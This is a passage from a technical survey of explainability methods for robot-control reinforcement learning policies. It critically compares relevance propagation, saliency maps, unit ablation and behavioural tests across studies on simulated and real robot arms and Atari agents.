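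In these policies, image-processing layers reduce the camera picture to a set of feature points, each a position in the image. Later layers combine the points with the body readings and output the torques. Kim and Choi added up the relevance of the image and of the body readings and averaged the shares over each movement:

| Task | Robot | Image : body |
|---|---|---|
| Reach one of four targets | simulated arm, 2 joints | 20:80 |
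| Insert a peg from four starting positions | simulated arm, 7 joints | 60:40 |
| Open a door with a hook from four starting positions | simulated arm, 7 joints | 30:70 |
| Touch the left gripper with a block held in the right | physical Baxter robot | 35:65 |

The shares are approximate. Among the body readings, positions generally had the most relevance and velocities the least.

These ratios do not measure how much the arm needs each input. The Baxter policy received no joint readings from the left arm, so the camera image was its only source of information about the target's location. Even so, the image received only 35% of the relevance.

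The ratios also depend on each scale's zero point, because the rule multiplies each reading by a weight. If engineers measured a joint angle from a different pose and adjusted the network's constants to compensate, the arm would move exactly as before, but the joint's relevance would change.

### Reliance on the image during a movement

In all four tasks, the relevance of the image was high at the first step and much lower later on, while the relevance of position rose steeply. Kim and Choi attribute this to the policies having learned a few trajectories. At the start, the joint positions don't reveal where the target is, so the policy needs the image to choose a trajectory. Once the arm is moving, its pose is enough to identify which one it is following.

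The explanation is plausible but slightly worrying if the arm is meant to track its target. A policy that identifies its path from the arm's pose might keep moving the arm toward the old location after the target has moved.

Kim and Choi tested this by shifting the target mid-movement to a random place between the training targets. The relevance of position dropped suddenly, and the relevance of the image and of velocity rose. Several steps later, position had recovered and velocity had fallen again. This suggests the image could still affect the action late in a movement, though the results describe relevance, not how accurately the arm reached the new target.

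Kim and Choi conclude that velocity is responsible for large movements and position for fine ones. But there is a simpler possible explanation for the velocity pattern, which could appear even if the network used velocity in the same way throughout. An arm slows down as it approaches its target, so its velocity readings approach zero, and a reading of zero always gets zero relevance. If the target moved and the arm sped up again, the relevance of velocity would tend to rise too.

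### Image points that look irrelevant

The heatmaps of the camera images gave high relevance to some areas that seemed irrelevant to the task. In simulated reaching, most feature points were on the target, but two elsewhere in the scene also had high relevance. In peg insertion, a point on the desk scored highly, as did points on the arm. In door opening, the points that seemed irrelevant scored higher than the others. The Baxter policy relied on the block and the arm, but also on areas at the top right and bottom of the image. All the policies completed their tasks, and Kim and Choi infer that a policy can succeed without referring to task-relevant image features.

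The heatmaps don't establish that. With a fixed camera, a feature point on the corner of a desk may have nearly the same coordinates in every frame. These coordinates, multiplied by their weights, add a constant to the units they feed, and LRP can give that constant a lot of relevance. The network would behave the same if the constant were part of its biases, the fixed numbers that units add to their inputs. Such a policy could take all its information about the scene from the target and still produce a strange heatmap. In the lever experiment, by contrast, Deep SHAP gave zero credit to the reading that never varied.

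Alternatively, the odd points may move with the arm or the target and give the policy a real cue that a person wouldn't think to use. In that case, the policy might fail if someone rearranged the desk. Holding a suspicious point at its usual position and rerunning the task would help distinguish the two cases, but Kim and Choi report no such test.

### Whether agreement between methods is evidence

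No one knows the correct relevance of each input, so Kim and Choi compared three methods: deep Taylor decomposition, guided backpropagation and Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP). RAP takes absolute values of the propagated relevance, then normalises them to separate relevant from irrelevant units. For peg insertion, the three methods gave somewhat different ratios but consistent trends over time. For instance, the relevance of the body readings rose at step 1 under all three.

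This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a coding error or a quirk of one rule. It is much weaker evidence that the explanations are correct, because all three methods involve multiplying by the input. Deep Taylor decomposition and RAP implicitly multiply the gradient by the input, and Kim and Choi multiplied the results of guided backpropagation by the input to make the comparison fair. If velocity's relevance falls because the arm slows down, all three methods would probably show the same fall.

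Sixt and colleagues found a more serious shared weakness. They tested several backward-propagation methods, including deep Taylor decomposition, z-plus LRP and guided backpropagation but not RAP, on image classifiers. Most of the resulting maps barely depended on the network's later layers. For one image, the z-plus maps explaining "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.

Under the z-plus rule, relevance loses track of the output it came from because each layer mixes it using only positive shares. Suppose there are two units per layer, A and B. Going back one layer, A passes 70% of its relevance to the earlier A and 30% to the earlier B, while B passes 40% to A and 60% to B. One torque starts with all its relevance on A and another with all of it on B:

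| Layers back | A's share, first torque | A's share, second torque |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | 61% | 52% |
| 3 | 58% | 56% |

After three layers, the two torques have nearly the same explanation, although they started with nothing in common. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, long chains of this kind converge to a single pattern. Even in a small six-layer network, random starting relevances pointed in almost exactly the same direction by the time they reached the first layer (the median cosine similarity was above 0.999999, where 1 means the same direction). DeepLIFT, the method behind Deep SHAP, avoided the problem because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other.

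Kim and Choi flip signs to make relevance non-negative. This prevents cancellation but also removes the negative values that Sixt and colleagues consider crucial for avoiding convergence. The severity of convergence depends on a policy's depth and weights, and no one seems to have measured it for Kim and Choi's policy. If it were severe, the image-to-body ratio could still change during a movement, because the shares depend on the current activations. But the ratio would reflect activity in the early layers and have little connection to the torques.

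Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) explain in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* why these methods produce such similar maps. They show that guided backpropagation, z-plus LRP and deep Taylor decomposition all filter out negative terms during the backward pass. In a network with random weights and one very wide hidden layer, this filtering approximately reproduces the input. The methods could therefore produce similar maps even for an untrained network.

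Researchers disagree somewhat about how damaging this is. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had already found that LRP maps fail to distinguish between classes, but attributed this to the pattern of active units, an explanation that Sixt and colleagues reject. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises testing explanations by randomising a network's weights from the last layer backwards. As Zheng and colleagues summarise it, strongly active units tend to stay influential after the randomisation, so we should expect some similarity between the maps. Randomisation tests also rank the methods differently from tests that remove high-scoring inputs.

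Even so, agreement among these three methods should add only a little confidence. Finding the same inputs with a method that works differently, such as covering parts of the image and rerunning the policy, would add more.

### Relevance for named parts of a robot

Relevance is easier to understand when it refers to a named part of the robot than to a patch of pixels. In *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains*, Taghian, Miwa and colleagues (2024) assign relevance to robot parts by applying LRP to graph networks, which process a set of connected objects. They tested the approach in two MuJoCo simulator environments and argue that it can help explain how policies differ and whether an agent can recover from a fault.

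*Representation Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms in Robotic Environments* (Taghian Jazi, 2022), the first author's master's thesis, describes the approach in detail. Each body part is a node in the graph, and each joint is a link with its own position and velocity. The network updates the links, then the nodes, then a global summary, and repeats this once before computing the torques. Taghian Jazi trained the policies with soft actor-critic, an actor-critic method that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied. To explain one torque, he set the other outputs to zero before propagating relevance back, so that torques with opposite signs couldn't cancel. He then averaged the scores over many time steps.

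The thesis's two main environments are HalfCheetah and Walker2D, simulated running and walking robots with six driven joints each. An appendix covers a version of the Fetch reaching task in which the policy commands seven arm joints separately. The goal's position had a high score for every joint except the wrist roll. Apart from the goal, five of the seven commands depended most on the reading from their own joint.

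Taghian Jazi checked the scores with simulated faults. In one set of tests he hid a part's readings, as if a sensor had failed, and in another he blocked a joint so that it couldn't apply torque. He expected performance to fall in proportion to the scores. Many of the results fitted. Hiding the goal from the arm caused a large drop, and hiding the torso readings left Walker2D unable to learn at all. But each robot also had exceptions:

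| Robot | Mismatches when hiding readings | Mismatches when blocking joints |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch arm | wrist roll scored too high, elbow flex too low | performance improved without the shoulder lift; shoulder pan scored too low |
| HalfCheetah | front foot scored too high | back foot scored slightly too low |
| Walker2D | left leg scored too low | performance improved without the left thigh |

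The wrist roll got a high score because its own command depended on it, but rolling the wrist hardly moves the gripper and doesn't bring it any closer to the goal. Kim and Choi's weighting by movement of the arm's end would probably have corrected this.

The scores for blocked joints have a weaker basis than those for hidden readings. Under LRP, the relevance from one torque adds up to roughly that torque, so a joint's average score would mostly reflect the size of its command. But Taghian Jazi divided each command's scores by their maximum, so the average instead reflects how evenly the relevance is spread over the readings. Neither quantity measures how much the task needs the joint, so it isn't surprising that some high-scoring joints turned out to be dispensable.

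The fault tests are also limited as checks on faithfulness. Taghian Jazi trained new agents for each fault, using ordinary fully connected networks because he wanted results that didn't depend on the architecture. A new agent can learn to do without a missing sensor even if the original policy relied on it heavily. The tests therefore indicate whether a robot could relearn its task after a fault, which helps in deciding whether to replace a broken part. Checking the explanation of the original policy would require running that policy with the sensor's reading hidden.

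More recent research on graph networks outside robotics could make such explanations more detailed. *On Explaining Equivariant Graph Networks via Improved Relevance Propagation* extends the deep Taylor rules to networks that process three-dimensional structures. Another form of LRP scores whole paths through a graph, which on an arm might run from the shoulder through the elbow to the wrist. Scoring a group of parts this way requires adding up exponentially many paths, but Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, found a way to avoid this exponential computation. On a robot, their method might give an entire forearm a single score that includes the interactions between its joints.

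## Saliency maps, unit removal and behavioural tests on the same arms

Kim and Choi's heatmaps left it unclear whether the odd image points mattered to the arm. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) drew saliency maps for a set of robot-arm policies. They also tested the same policies by altering the scene to see whether the arm still reached its target, and by switching off parts of the network. The maps sometimes don't match what the arms did.

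### Forty policies for two simulated arms

The two arms are the Fetch, in a version of the reaching task, and the Jaco, an assistive arm from KINOVA. Each arm has to get within 10 cm of a red ball. The policy doesn't receive the ball's coordinates, so it has to find the ball in a colour image of 64 × 64 pixels. On the Fetch, the policy moves the gripper up to 5 cm along each of three axes per step, and the ball is always on the table. On the Jaco, it sets the speeds of six joints, and the ball can be anywhere in a 40 cm cube, which makes the task harder. Each movement or joint speed has five possible levels. The network scores every level, and during tests the arm uses the highest-scoring one.

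Dai and colleagues trained the policies using PPO and a reward of 1 for reaching the ball and 0 otherwise. The network has two layers of image filters, a fully connected layer, a recurrent layer and an output layer. The recurrent layer keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that carries information from one time step to the next.

Half of the policies learned with domain randomisation, which varies the simulation to help a policy work in the real world. Here, the colours and textures of everything except the ball changed at every time step. Half of the policies with randomisation, and half of those without it, also received proprioception. With two arms, this makes eight conditions, and five training runs for each produced 40 policies.

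The table gives the share of balls that the policies reached within 20 steps, averaged over the five runs:

| Arm, training visuals, inputs | Standard scene | Red cube added | Dim light | Camera moved 20 cm | Invisible arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch, fixed, camera only | 1.000 | 0.775 | 0.467 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| Fetch, fixed, camera and body | 1.000 | 0.243 | 0.325 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fetch, randomised, camera only | 0.983 | 0.913 | 0.893 | 0.093 | 0.000 |
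| Fetch, randomised, camera and body | 0.997 | 0.963 | 0.983 | 0.153 | 0.023 |
| Jaco, fixed, camera only | 0.995 | 0.274 | 0.874 | 0.394 | 0.000 |
| Jaco, fixed, camera and body | 0.995 | 0.258 | 0.587 | 0.399 | 0.001 |
| Jaco, randomised, camera only | 0.650 | 0.636 | 0.473 | 0.141 | 0.007 |
| Jaco, randomised, camera and body | 0.991 | 0.970 | 0.442 | 0.356 | 0.916 |

Domain randomisation helped a lot with the added cube. It helped much less when the camera moved, which isn't surprising because the camera had stayed still during training. In dim light it helped the Fetch but not the Jaco.

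The Jaco policies trained with randomisation and without proprioception reached nearly every ball in randomised scenes but only 65% in the simulator's plain, standard scene. Dai and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the randomised visuals. Changing the colours once per attempt, instead of at every step, did not change the gap.

### Three ways to draw a saliency map

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues developed for image classifiers, uses the responses of a layer of image filters. Filter $k$ produces a grid of numbers $A^k$ that shows where in the picture it responded. For an output $y$ and a grid of $m\times n$ positions,

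$$\omega_k=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad S=\max\Big(0,\;\sum_k\omega_kA^k\Big).$$

The weight $\omega_k$ is how much the output changes, on average, when filter $k$ responds slightly more strongly. The map $S$ is the sum of the grids multiplied by these weights, with negative values set to zero. For a classifier, $y$ is the score of a class such as "cat". Dai and colleagues instead made one map for each action and found the maps hard to interpret. They suggest that one reason may be a mixture of positive and negative contributions.

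The averaging in $\omega_k$ also seems badly suited to reaching. A cat raises the "cat" score wherever it is in the picture, but the arm should move left for a ball on the left and right for a ball on the right. A filter that responds to red could therefore raise the "move left" score at some positions and lower it at others. Its average effect might be close to zero, and the ball would hardly show up on the map even though the arm was following it.

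Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan and colleagues, compares the image $x$ with a baseline image $x^0$. The method fades gradually from the baseline to the real image and averages the gradient for each pixel along the way:

$$S_i=(x_i-x_i^0)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x^0+\alpha(x-x^0)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The fading matters when an output stops responding beyond some level. Suppose the output equals a pixel's brightness up to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 for anything brighter. If the pixel's brightness is 1, the gradient there is zero, so a plain gradient map would assign the pixel no importance. As the pixel fades from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, which equals the pixel's effect on the output.

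A pixel that matches the baseline always gets zero credit. With a black baseline, a common choice, the method can't credit a black gripper.

The occlusion method, which Zeiler and Fergus applied to image classifiers, covers one small patch of the image at a time and measures how far the outputs move:

$$S_{m,n}=\big\lVert F(x)-F(x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n})\big\rVert_2.$$

Here $x^{\text{occ}}_{m,n}$ is the image with the patch at position $(m,n)$ covered, and $F$ gives the scores for all the action levels. The distance combines every joint or axis into one number, so the map shows which image regions the policy is sensitive to, but not how each region affected the direction of the arm's movement.

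Dai and colleagues used occlusion for their main comparisons because its maps looked the most interpretable across all the policies, a judgement they call subjective. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, this is a reason to find the maps plausible but little evidence of whether they are faithful.

### The patch that looked like a ball

The saliency map depends heavily on what covers the patch. A grey square can look like a grey object, so earlier work on Atari-playing agents had blurred the patch instead. When Dai and colleagues tried blurring, some policies responded to the blurred spot as if it were the ball, so the map highlighted a place where nothing important had been.

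They replaced the blur with circular patches, 5 pixels in radius, from an average of the camera frames in a large set of test runs. Covering the ball with the matching piece of this average image roughly replaces it with what the camera usually sees there. Using the average image as the baseline also improved integrated gradients.

This repair worked because Dai and colleagues already knew how the policies behaved. They could see that a policy reached the ball reliably, so strong saliency in an empty place looked like a fault in the method. If the policy had often missed, it would have been much harder to tell whether the map or the policy was at fault.

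The average image has the same limitation as the background data in the lever study. Anything that looks the same in every frame, such as a fixed part of the robot's base, gets no saliency.

### A red cube next to the ball

Dai and colleagues put a red cube in the scene, about as wide as the red ball. If a map highlights the cube, we might expect the cube to distract the arm.

Saliency maps did not predict how much the cube would reduce success for two Jaco policies trained without domain randomisation. The policy with only a camera had strong saliency on the cube, while the policy that also received proprioception had very little. Yet the cube reduced average success by a similar amount in both, from 0.995 to 0.274 for the first policy and to 0.258 for the second.

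For the Fetch policies with randomisation, the results seemed to be the opposite of what the maps suggested. Success fell only from 0.997 to 0.963 for the policy with proprioception, whose map highlighted the cube, but from 0.983 to 0.913 for the policy without proprioception, whose map left the cube dark.

One weakness of these comparisons is that each map comes from the best of five training runs, while the success rates average all five. Dai and colleagues also tested the best policy from each condition with the cube in nine different places. The two Jaco policies scored 0.18 and 0.20, so they were about equally vulnerable. The two Fetch policies also scored about the same, at 0.50 without proprioception and 0.49 with it. The Jaco mismatch therefore still holds, but the Fetch reversal probably doesn't, although the two Fetch maps still differed while their success rates were nearly equal.

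Domain randomisation also looks less protective in the second test. The Jaco condition with randomisation and proprioception kept a success rate of 0.970 in the first test, with the cube in its original place, but its best policy reached only 0.46 across the nine places. Dai and colleagues conclude from the small spread in the results that the cube's location has little effect, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop from the first test.

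One reason a map can fail to predict behaviour may be that the occlusion formula measures changes in the scores, but the arm only uses the highest one. Suppose the top two scores for the elbow are 2.0 for "slow" and 1.9 for "fast". If covering a patch swaps them, the distance between the old and new scores is only 0.14, but the elbow changes speed. If the scores are 5 and 1 and covering a patch lowers the 5 to 3, the distance is 2, but the elbow's action stays the same. Dai and colleagues considered comparing action probabilities instead of scores and found that this gave similar maps, but probabilities can also change a lot without changing which action is most likely.

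A map also describes a single frame, so it can miss the effect of small errors that add up over many steps.

### Making the arm invisible

To reach a ball, a policy needs information about where its own arm is. Policies with proprioception could get this from their joint readings or from the image. Dai and colleagues reran the tests with the simulated robot made transparent, so that the arm moved as usual but the camera no longer showed it.

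Success fell to almost zero in seven of the eight conditions. Only the Jaco policies with both randomisation and proprioception kept working, with a success rate of 0.916. Constantly changing colours may have made the image of the arm less useful than the joint readings, which stayed clean, but the same combination didn't have this effect on the Fetch.

The success is easier to interpret than the failures. A policy that reaches 92% of the balls without seeing its arm doesn't need to see it. The policies that fail may have needed the arm's image to locate the arm, or they may have reacted badly to a scene unlike any in their training. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out the second explanation.

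The maps agreed with this test in some cases. For the Fetch policy with proprioception but no randomisation, the map highlighted the gripper, and making the arm invisible cut success to zero. This suggests that the policy relied on seeing its arm even though its joint readings were a cleaner source of information.

In other cases the maps would have misled. For the Fetch policy with both randomisation and proprioception, the map did not highlight the gripper, and Dai and colleagues infer that randomisation had removed the policy's reliance on seeing it. But with the arm invisible, policies trained this way succeeded only 2.3% of the time. The evidence doesn't settle whether they still needed the image of the arm in some way that the map missed or were confused by the unfamiliar scene.

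The Jaco policy trained with randomisation but without proprioception had a similar problem. Its map seemed at first to show nothing around the arm. But the camera was its only source of information, so it had to be locating the arm visually, and on a closer look there was faint saliency there. Dai and colleagues use this case to argue that saliency maps shouldn't be the only tool for analysing a policy. The argument is good because they knew what to look for only from how they had set up the experiment.

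### What a filter responds to, and what happens without it

Activation maximisation searches for an image that makes a chosen filter respond as strongly as possible. Dai and colleagues used this procedure:

1. Start from an image of random pixels.
2. Rescale it slightly, shift it and blur it, which discourages meaningless fine patterns.
3. Compute how each pixel would change the filter's average response, and adjust the image a small step in the direction that raises it.
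4. Clip the pixels to the valid range, and repeat for 20 rounds.

In the second layer, the Fetch policies without randomisation had many filters that responded most strongly to mostly red images. The policies with randomisation had filters that responded most strongly to images resembling the ball, red with blue-green around it. This fits the cube test, in which success rates fell more for the Fetch policies without randomisation, because a network that responds mostly to red should have trouble distinguishing a red cube from a red ball.

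Since pictures like these are open to interpretation, Dai and colleagues also measured how spatially organised the filters were. They split each filter's weights into wave patterns of different frequencies, wrote $p_{u,v}$ for the share of the total power in each pattern, and computed the entropy

$$H=-\sum_{u,v}p_{u,v}\log p_{u,v}.$$

Random weights have high entropy because their power is spread across all frequencies, while striped or edge-like filters have low entropy. Randomisation lowered the entropy clearly in the first layer but only slightly in the second. The measure misses very localised patterns because a single bright spot also spreads its power across a wide range of frequencies.

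Unit ablation tests whether a filter matters to the task. Dai and colleagues set the output of each filter in both image layers to zero, one at a time, and reran the policy on a grid of ball positions. Removing any one filter barely affected the Fetch policies. The effects on the Jaco policies varied more, and a few first-layer filters were very important.

One of the filters shows why it is worth doing both tests. In the Jaco policy with randomisation and proprioception, several first-layer filters appeared to be dead, meaning that activation maximisation found no pattern that excited them. The preferred image of one was almost completely black. But when Dai and colleagues removed it, success fell from 81% to 72%. (The 81% is well below this condition's usual score in the standard scene, so it probably comes from their tests with added camera noise.)

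A black image doesn't necessarily mean that a filter is dead. A filter with negative weights and a positive bias responds most strongly to darkness, so its preferred image would be black even if it worked well. It might also have supplied a fairly constant signal that later layers depended on, in which case setting it to zero would disrupt those layers without removing any information about the scene. Replacing the filter's output with its average value would help separate these possibilities.

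The ablations didn't support Dai and colleagues' expectation that randomisation would make the filters more redundant, so that losing one would matter less. In noisy scenes, policies trained with randomisation already performed better before any filter was removed. When a policy was doing poorly in unfamiliar conditions, removing a filter sometimes improved its success. The effect of an ablation on success therefore depends on the test scene as well as on the filter.

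Ablating one filter at a time can also miss redundant filters. If two filters detect the ball equally well, removing either may have no effect, although removing both would stop the arm from finding it. Testing pairs would catch this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of filters.

### Resetting layers and freezing the memory

Layer re-initialisation resets one layer's weights to their values from earlier in training and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. If the policy still works, the later changes to that layer weren't important. In the Fetch policies, resetting the output layer to its random starting weights did little harm. Policies trained with randomisation were more sensitive to resets to weights from the early and middle parts of training, which suggests that their layers took longer to learn.

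Returning the recurrent layer to its starting weights also did little harm to performance in nearly every condition. This doesn't establish whether the policies used memory, so Dai and colleagues tested that separately by holding the hidden state at its average value, which stopped the layer from carrying information from one step to the next. They used the average rather than zero because the network might have learned to rely on a constant value in the hidden state.

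Without randomisation, this recurrent ablation had little effect, at worst causing a fall from 0.995 to 0.919. With randomisation, the Fetch policies that had only a camera fell from 0.983 to 0.658, and the Jaco policies with proprioception fell from 0.991 to 0.746. So the policies with randomisation depended on memory, even though most still worked without the trained weights of the layer that provided it.

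These results are compatible because resetting the recurrent layer to random weights tests whether its training mattered, while freezing the hidden state tests whether the information in it matters. A layer with random weights still mixes earlier inputs into its hidden state, and the output layer may be able to use that mixture. Reporting only the reset test would have been misleading.

### Entangled activations

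Entanglement measures how thoroughly a network's activations from different scenes mix together. Dai and colleagues recorded activations in their various test scenes and used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, to reduce each one to a point in two dimensions. They then computed

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{n=1}^{B}\Big(\log\sum_{b\neq n}e^{-\lVert x_n-x_b\rVert^2/T}-\log\sum_{\substack{a\neq n\\ y_a=y_n}}e^{-\lVert x_n-x_a\rVert^2/T}\Big).$$

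Each of the $B$ points has a position $x_n$ and a label $y_n$ for the scene it came from, and $T$ sets how quickly closeness falls with distance. The first sum measures how close a point is to all the others, and the second includes only those from the same scene. If the scenes form separate clusters, the two sums are nearly equal and the score is close to zero. If points from two equally common scenes mix completely, the first sum is about twice the second and the score is about 0.69.

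Randomisation raised the score in every layer that Dai and colleagues measured. In the recurrent layer of the Jaco policies with proprioception, for example, it rose from 0.66 to 1.37. They interpret this as evidence that randomisation makes a network largely ignore irrelevant visual changes, which is usually desirable. (Research on disentangled features uses the word in another sense, for whether different properties have separate units.)

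But some visual changes are relevant to the task. In these Jaco policies, activations from the shifted-camera scene typically mixed with those from the standard scene. A network that doesn't detect the camera's move will get the ball's position wrong, and success fell to 35.6% with randomisation and 39.9% without it. Activations under camera noise were among the least mixed with the standard ones, yet the policies with randomisation still reached 90% of the balls. So an engineer can't tell from a high mixing score whether the policy will cope with a change. A high score may even be a warning sign if the arm ought to respond to the change.

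### Arm joints on the maps in Habitat 2.0

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simulator for household robots and used Grad-CAM on a harder task. A simulated Fetch robot had to pick up one object from a cluttered surface, such as a kitchen counter, without too many collisions. Its policy, trained by reinforcement learning for 100 million steps, received proprioception, the object's starting coordinates, and images from cameras on the head and arm.

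Szot and colleagues computed a Grad-CAM map for each of the three directions of movement and averaged them. In scenes from both cameras, the averaged maps tended to highlight the arm's joints, which suggested to them that the policy had learned to track the arm. They warn that inferences from saliency maps have many problems, and that this one is a speculative starting point for investigation, not a finding.

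The warning is also justified because Grad-CAM keeps only the regions that increase an output value. When the arm moves in a negative direction, the regions responsible for that movement can disappear from the map, and averaging the three maps doesn't restore them.

In another experiment, Szot and colleagues removed the arm from the camera images throughout training. All their camera arrangements, including this one, led to success rates of roughly 80% to 92%, so a policy can learn to pick up objects without seeing its arm. As with the agents that Taghian Jazi retrained after simulated faults, though, this doesn't show whether the policy used for the saliency maps relied on seeing its arm. Making the arm invisible only after training, as Dai and colleagues did, would test this more directly.

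Even more surprisingly, the policies with no cameras succeeded 78% of the time. They received the object's coordinates but not the clutter's, and they learned to move slowly and get past the clutter by touch. They exceeded the contact-force limit twice as often as policies with cameras and picked up the wrong object three times as often. Since so much of the task is possible without vision, a bright region on a saliency map could easily mark something the policy responds to but doesn't need.

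### Saliency maps for larger robot models

Researchers now use the same methods on much larger policies. In *Beyond performance*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025) used a version of Grad-CAM to investigate why Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, failed in simulation. Octo learned from a large collection of recordings of real robots. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and a separate action head turns its internal output into movements.

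Kube and colleagues tested whether Octo could control a simulated UR5e arm to touch an object identified by colour or shape. Neither the small nor the base version could, so they froze the main network and trained new action heads by reinforcement learning. About 50 setups failed. To check their code, they replaced Octo's output with the true offset from the gripper to the object, and the best heads then succeeded every time.

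This control makes a bug in the reward or the simulator unlikely, but it doesn't prove Kube and colleagues' conclusion that Octo's output lacked the necessary information. The output could have contained the information in a form that reinforcement learning failed to pick up. A three-number vector pointing to the object is far easier to learn from than a long list of activations, and it also makes the instruction unnecessary.

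Octo's internal output has no classes and no readable actions, so the sum of all its components serves as $y$ in the Grad-CAM formula. A second set of maps, with every $\omega_k$ set to 1, shows where the early image filters respond before the rest of the network has any influence.

On a tidy photograph from Octo's training data, the base version's saliency map moved from the area beside a pot to an eggplant when the instruction changed. In simulation, the two versions appeared to fail differently. The base version's image filters mostly highlighted irrelevant areas. The small version's filters highlighted the objects and the gripper, but naming a different object did not change the map. Kube and colleagues conclude that the base version had overfitted to its training images, while the small version had trouble connecting language to unfamiliar scenes.

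If this is right, the same failure would need a different repair in each version. In the randomisation check, which gave the main network random weights, most maps went blank and the rest looked like noise, so the maps depend on what the network learned.

Adding up the components could still hide an effect of the instruction. If naming the ball raises one component by 1 and lowers another by 1, the sum stays the same, and the map might too, even though an action head could easily use the difference. A map that doesn't change is therefore weak evidence that the instruction had no effect. Kube and colleagues also judged the maps by eye and treated some unexpected ones as outliers or as signs of flaws in the model, which makes it difficult for any map to count as evidence against the method.

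Much recent work also uses saliency maps as illustrations. *Rethinking Implicit Spatial Representation in Visuomotor Policy Learning* (2026) compares ways of summarising image features on three manipulation tasks, and reports that its preferred method gives maps more tightly centred on the object and gripper. *Tac2Pix* (2026) compares Grad-CAM maps for policies with and without touch information when something blocks the camera's view. Without the paper's method of combining touch and vision, the highlighted regions tended to drift away from the object and the hand. Both observations are reasonable, but the Jaco policies suggest that a tidy map does not necessarily mean a robust policy.

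*See like a Robot* (2026) adds a behavioural test. Its policy, SeeR-VLA, receives pointmaps, images in which each pixel stores a position in space. The saliency maps show how strongly a small change in each pixel's coordinates would change the action, and they highlight the target object. To check this, the researchers masked the object and the robot in the pointmaps across eight pick-and-place tasks, and success fell. Success was higher when they instead moved the same mask to an irrelevant place (51.5%) or masked the same number of scattered pixels (52.5%).

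The two extra masks are needed because hiding any large part of an input might disrupt a policy. Comparing masks of equal size makes it much more likely that the policy relied on the coordinates of the object and robot in particular. The test can't show how the policy uses those coordinates. Its result also covers the whole task, so it doesn't confirm the saliency map for any particular moment.

The masking used in occlusion tests can also correct a policy while it runs. In *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues found that robot policies often pick up misleading patterns from their training data. Their method compares the action probabilities for the original image with those for a copy in which the object is masked, and uses the difference to shift the policy towards actions that depend on the object. The method requires someone to decide beforehand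 which object should matter.

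## Testing whether explanations are faithful and whether they help people

Besides making saliency maps, Dai and colleagues changed the scene and counted how often the Fetch and Jaco arms reached the ball. They found that saliency was a poor guide to success. Researchers check saliency maps in three main ways: they randomise the network's weights and see whether the map changes, delete or restore the inputs that the map ranks highest, or change the scene to test a claim drawn from the map. Most of this work uses Atari games, where thousands of test runs are easy to do.

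### Randomising weights and restoring pixels

Adebayo and colleagues proposed the weight-randomisation test for image classifiers in 2018. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied it to agents trained on four games:

1. Draw the saliency map for the trained network.
2. Replace the output layer's weights with random ones and draw the map again.
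3. Randomise the next layer down as well, redraw, and continue to the input.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

They did this for 1,000 states per game and five methods, all of which alter parts of the image and measure the effect on the output. According to Saulières's summary, all five depended on the trained weights, but Noise Sensitivity did so only weakly. This method blurs a small spot at a time, and its maps changed less than plain occlusion maps did when the output layer was made random. That is a bad sign, because the network scores its actions in the output layer.

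A deletion test is an erasure test on pixels, which checks how quickly the agent's preference for its original action fades. Huber and colleagues ran the test in reverse, since deleting pixels is too similar to how these maps are made in the first place. Their insertion test starts from a fully covered image and uncovers 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the picture, in the order given by the map. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ of $K$ steps and $c$ is the agent's score for its original action, the result is the average

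$$\text{AUC}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}c\big(x^{(k)}\big).$$

With four steps, a map that ranks the decisive pixels first might give scores of 0.8, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.925. A map that ranks them last might give 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, for an average of 0.475.

These agents output $Q$-values, and a pixel showing that the player has lives left could raise every $Q$-value equally without affecting which action the agent chooses. Huber and colleagues therefore measured $Q$ and the advantage separately, and the methods performed quite differently on the two. They also tested two ways of covering the image, with black and with random colours, because earlier research had found that the covering affects the result.

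One weakness is that each method's settings were tuned on the same insertion test used to compare the methods. This is better than the common practice of adjusting settings until the maps look reasonable, but it probably inflates the scores somewhat. The half-covered images are also unlike anything the agents saw in training, so an agent's response to them may not reveal much about how it normally plays.

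### Forty-six claims and three experiments

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) avoided unnatural images by changing the game itself. They used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets a researcher move any object and then draws a normal frame.

They first surveyed how researchers used saliency maps. In 11 of a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents. All 46 treated the bright regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence, which in one case was just more saliency maps from more games. Some claims were hard to test. For example, it is unclear what result would count against the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but mistaken it for an enemy.

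Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form: certain objects are salient, so the agent has learned a certain representation, which leads to a certain behaviour. They used three kinds of saliency map to test three such claims about agents trained with an actor-critic method.

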